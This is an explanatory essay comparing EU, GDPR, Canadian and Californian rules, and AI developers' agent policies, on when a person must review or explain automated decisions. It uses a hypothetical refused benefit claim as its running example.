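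The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people affected by a decision the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation if an office bases the decision on a high-risk system and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

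By that standard, the office would have to tell Jonas that his savings counted against him and by how much. That might be a better explanation than many officials would give him. But the duty belongs to the office as a whole, which can meet it without anyone defending the weight it gave to his savings.

### Decisions with "similarly significant" effects

The EU's older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) takes a different approach from the AI Act. As adopted in 2016, its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The law's examples are an automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruiting without any human intervention.

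The test in Article 22 considers how bad an error would be, but not how probable it is or how complex the decision is. In their guidelines, European data protection authorities ask whether a decision significantly affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact is prolonged or permanent, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. These terms are still vague, and people can reasonably disagree about whether an online price that is 50 euros too high affects someone significantly.

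Legal effects, however, count whatever their size. An automated decision to cut someone's benefit by one euro has a legal effect, so nobody needs to ask whether the effect is significant. The law can therefore cover a trivial loss of a legal entitlement even when it is unclear whether it covers a larger private loss.

Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. A benefits office would normally need a law authorising its automated decisions, and that law must provide suitable safeguards. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, people must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their point of view, and contest the decision.

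A person's involvement matters much more under Article 22 of the GDPR than under the AI Act, because Article 22 applies only where the machine decides alone. Data protection authorities don't let an office avoid it by having an official approve everything, unless she has the authority and competence to change the decision and actually considers the relevant data. A credit agency also can't always avoid it by leaving the final decision to a lender. In December 2023, in a case about the German agency Schufa, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to deal with someone.

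### Canada's four levels

Canada scores automated systems instead of listing them. Before a federal department uses one for administrative decisions, it must fill in a questionnaire that produces the score. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says this applies even if an officer makes the final decision.

The questions in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* carry different weights and cover the system's design, its algorithm, the type of decision, its impact and the data. Impacts include effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on ecosystems. The score also depends on how long the effects would last and how reversible they are. One question is whether the system would replace human decisions that require judgment or discretion, which comes closer to addressing the decision's complexity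 than anything in the European rules.

The total, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system on one of four levels. A system on level 1 or 2 (up to 50%) may decide without a person directly involved, but on level 3 or 4 (above 50%) a human has to make the final decision. Other duties start at different levels. For example, the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside experts to review any system on level 2 or above.

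This is a weighted sum with thresholds, so it has the drawbacks of both. Points for sensitive data can offset a mild impact, and a point or two can decide whether applicants get a human decision-maker. The tool also deducts 15% from the impact score if a department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards. A system that scored 55% would then drop below 50%, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision.

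That may be reasonable if the safeguards prevent errors. But if a person is supposed to decide so that someone can give Jonas reasons, the deduction is much harder to justify, because his claim to an answer doesn't depend on how rare errors like the one in his case are.

In a 2024 version of its tool, the Government of Canada told departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they didn't know the answer to a question. A department that knew little about the harm its system could do would therefore have got a lower score than one that had investigated and found a serious risk. The European Commission, by contrast, reads exemptions narrowly, so doubtful cases tend not to be exempt.

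Canada's directive makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone else chosen by the head of the department, responsible for completing the assessment and meeting the other requirements. These include giving people a meaningful explanation of how and why the department made its decision. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that anyone chosen in the assistant deputy minister's place must be a senior official. With one official responsible, Parliament or a journalist would know whom to ask about the policy, but that official is unlikely to know anything about Jonas.

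### California's significant decisions

Rules that California approved in September 2025 apply to businesses rather than public authorities. They define a "significant decision" as one that provides or denies someone financial or lending services, housing, education, work or pay, or healthcare. Businesses that use automated technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

As with the EU's Annex III, legislators and regulators weighed the harm when they wrote the list, so a business doesn't have to calculate an error rate. But the rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business stays outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These criteria describe a useful overseer better than a job title would, though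 it will be hard to check that the person really analyses the output.

If no such person is involved, people can generally opt out of the automated decision unless the business lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn it. California thus allows businesses to use the cheaper arrangement, in which a person reviews a case only after a complaint.

### When an AI agent should stop and ask

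An AI agent that answers mail, edits files and buys things takes many small steps that no legislator could list. The companies that make agents therefore write rules about when an agent should ask a person before continuing.

Anthropic published such rules in January 2026 in its constitution for Claude, a document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The constitution says that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to avoid the wait, such as asking a question while it continues with other work, or making choices that people can easily see and reverse. But Claude should take special care before a potentially destructive action, because that is when waiting for a person is most likely to be worth the time.

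A simple calculation shows why reversibility matters so much here. Suppose an agent is about to delete some old files, there is a 1% chance that someone still needs them, and asking would cost 10 euros' worth of delay. If there is a backup and restoring it costs 50 euros, deleting the files without asking has an expected cost of

0.01 × €50 = €0.50

and the agent should go ahead. If there is no backup and replacing the files would cost 20,000 euros, the expected cost is 200 euros, and it should ask. The error is equally probable in both cases. (Anthropic gives no such formula and leaves the weighing to the model's judgment.)

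The constitution also says that when an AI agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone approved. Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, especially if the action would be harmful or irrevocable. Without such a rule, a chain of agents could carry out a decision that no person made.

OpenAI has used more of a list. When it launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said the agent would ask permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as a purchase. OpenAI also required the user to watch some tasks, such as sending emails, and trained the agent to refuse others, such as bank transfers. A list is easier to predict than a model's judgment, but it treats emails much the same whether they arrange lunch or submit a resignation.

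These rules mostly protect the person who uses the agent. For example, the agent asks her to confirm a purchase because it is her money. If the agent turns down someone's application on her behalf, nobody consults the applicant, and his interests are considered only if she thinks of him when the agent asks for her approval.

### One refusal under each rule

Suppose a machine alone decides Jonas's hardship claim and wrongly refuses him 2,000 euros.

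Under the AI Act, the machine is high-risk because it evaluates whether Jonas is eligible for a benefit. Its provider can't use the exemption, because weighing his savings against his needs is neither a procedural nor a preparatory task, and probably counts as profiling. Once the duties apply, Jonas can expect someone to supervise the machine and can ask the office for an explanation.

Because the refusal has a legal effect and no person took part in it, the GDPR allows it only if one of the exceptions applies. For a public office, that would normally mean a law that authorises such decisions and includes suitable safeguards. If an official had seriously considered his claim with the help of the machine's output, Article 22 wouldn't apply, but the machine would still be high-risk under the AI Act.

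In Canada, the score of the whole system would determine whether an official had to decide Jonas's case. If the department considered a lost benefit a moderate harm and easy to repay, the system might be rated level 2 and could refuse him without an official. If the department gave more weight to applicants who lose their homes, the system might reach level 3, which requires one. California's rules wouldn't help him, because a public benefits office isn't a business, but they would if a bank's software refused him a loan.

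An agent that follows Anthropic's constitution might well refuse Jonas's claim without asking anyone. The office has told it to decide claims and can reverse a refusal later, so refusing doesn't look like a destructive action. The agent would see it as one only if it considered that Jonas might lose his flat before anyone reversed the refusal.

The rules use the following factors:

| Rule | Badness | Probability | Complexity | Other factors | What a person does |
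|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, list of uses | Weighed in advance | Weighed in advance | No | The machine's part in the decision | Supervises the system |
| AI Act, additions to the list | Yes | Yes | No | Reversibility, dependence, unequal power, redress, benefits | Supervises the system, once the use is listed |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | No | No | Whether a machine decides alone | Intervenes where safeguards require it |
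| Canada | Yes | Indirectly | In part | Duration, reversibility, data | Makes the final decision on levels 3 and 4 |
| California | Weighed in advance | No | No | Whether a machine replaces human judgment | Hears appeals, or decides for those who opt out |
| Anthropic's constitution | Yes | Left to judgment | No | Reversibility, cost of waiting | Confirms the action |

Every rule depends on how bad an error would be, judged either in advance or case by case. The probability of an error matters mainly in rules that aim to prevent harm, and the complexity of the decision hardly matters in any of them. One explanation is that regulators can list decisions about benefits, loans and jobs much more easily than decisions in which values conflict. The law therefore often ignores the complexity of Jonas's claim, which is his strongest reason for wanting a person to explain the decision.

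Only Canada's upper levels require a person to make the final decision in every case, and even that person can answer for the decision only if they judge the claim themselves instead of approving the machine's suggestion. Under the AI Act, an overseer has authority over the system but doesn't owe Jonas any reasons. The office owes him an explanation, but no particular person has to take responsibility for it. To give Jonas someone who can answer for the decision, a law would have to connect the authority to the explanation, for example by requiring that whoever signs the explanation has reconsidered the claim and can change the result.
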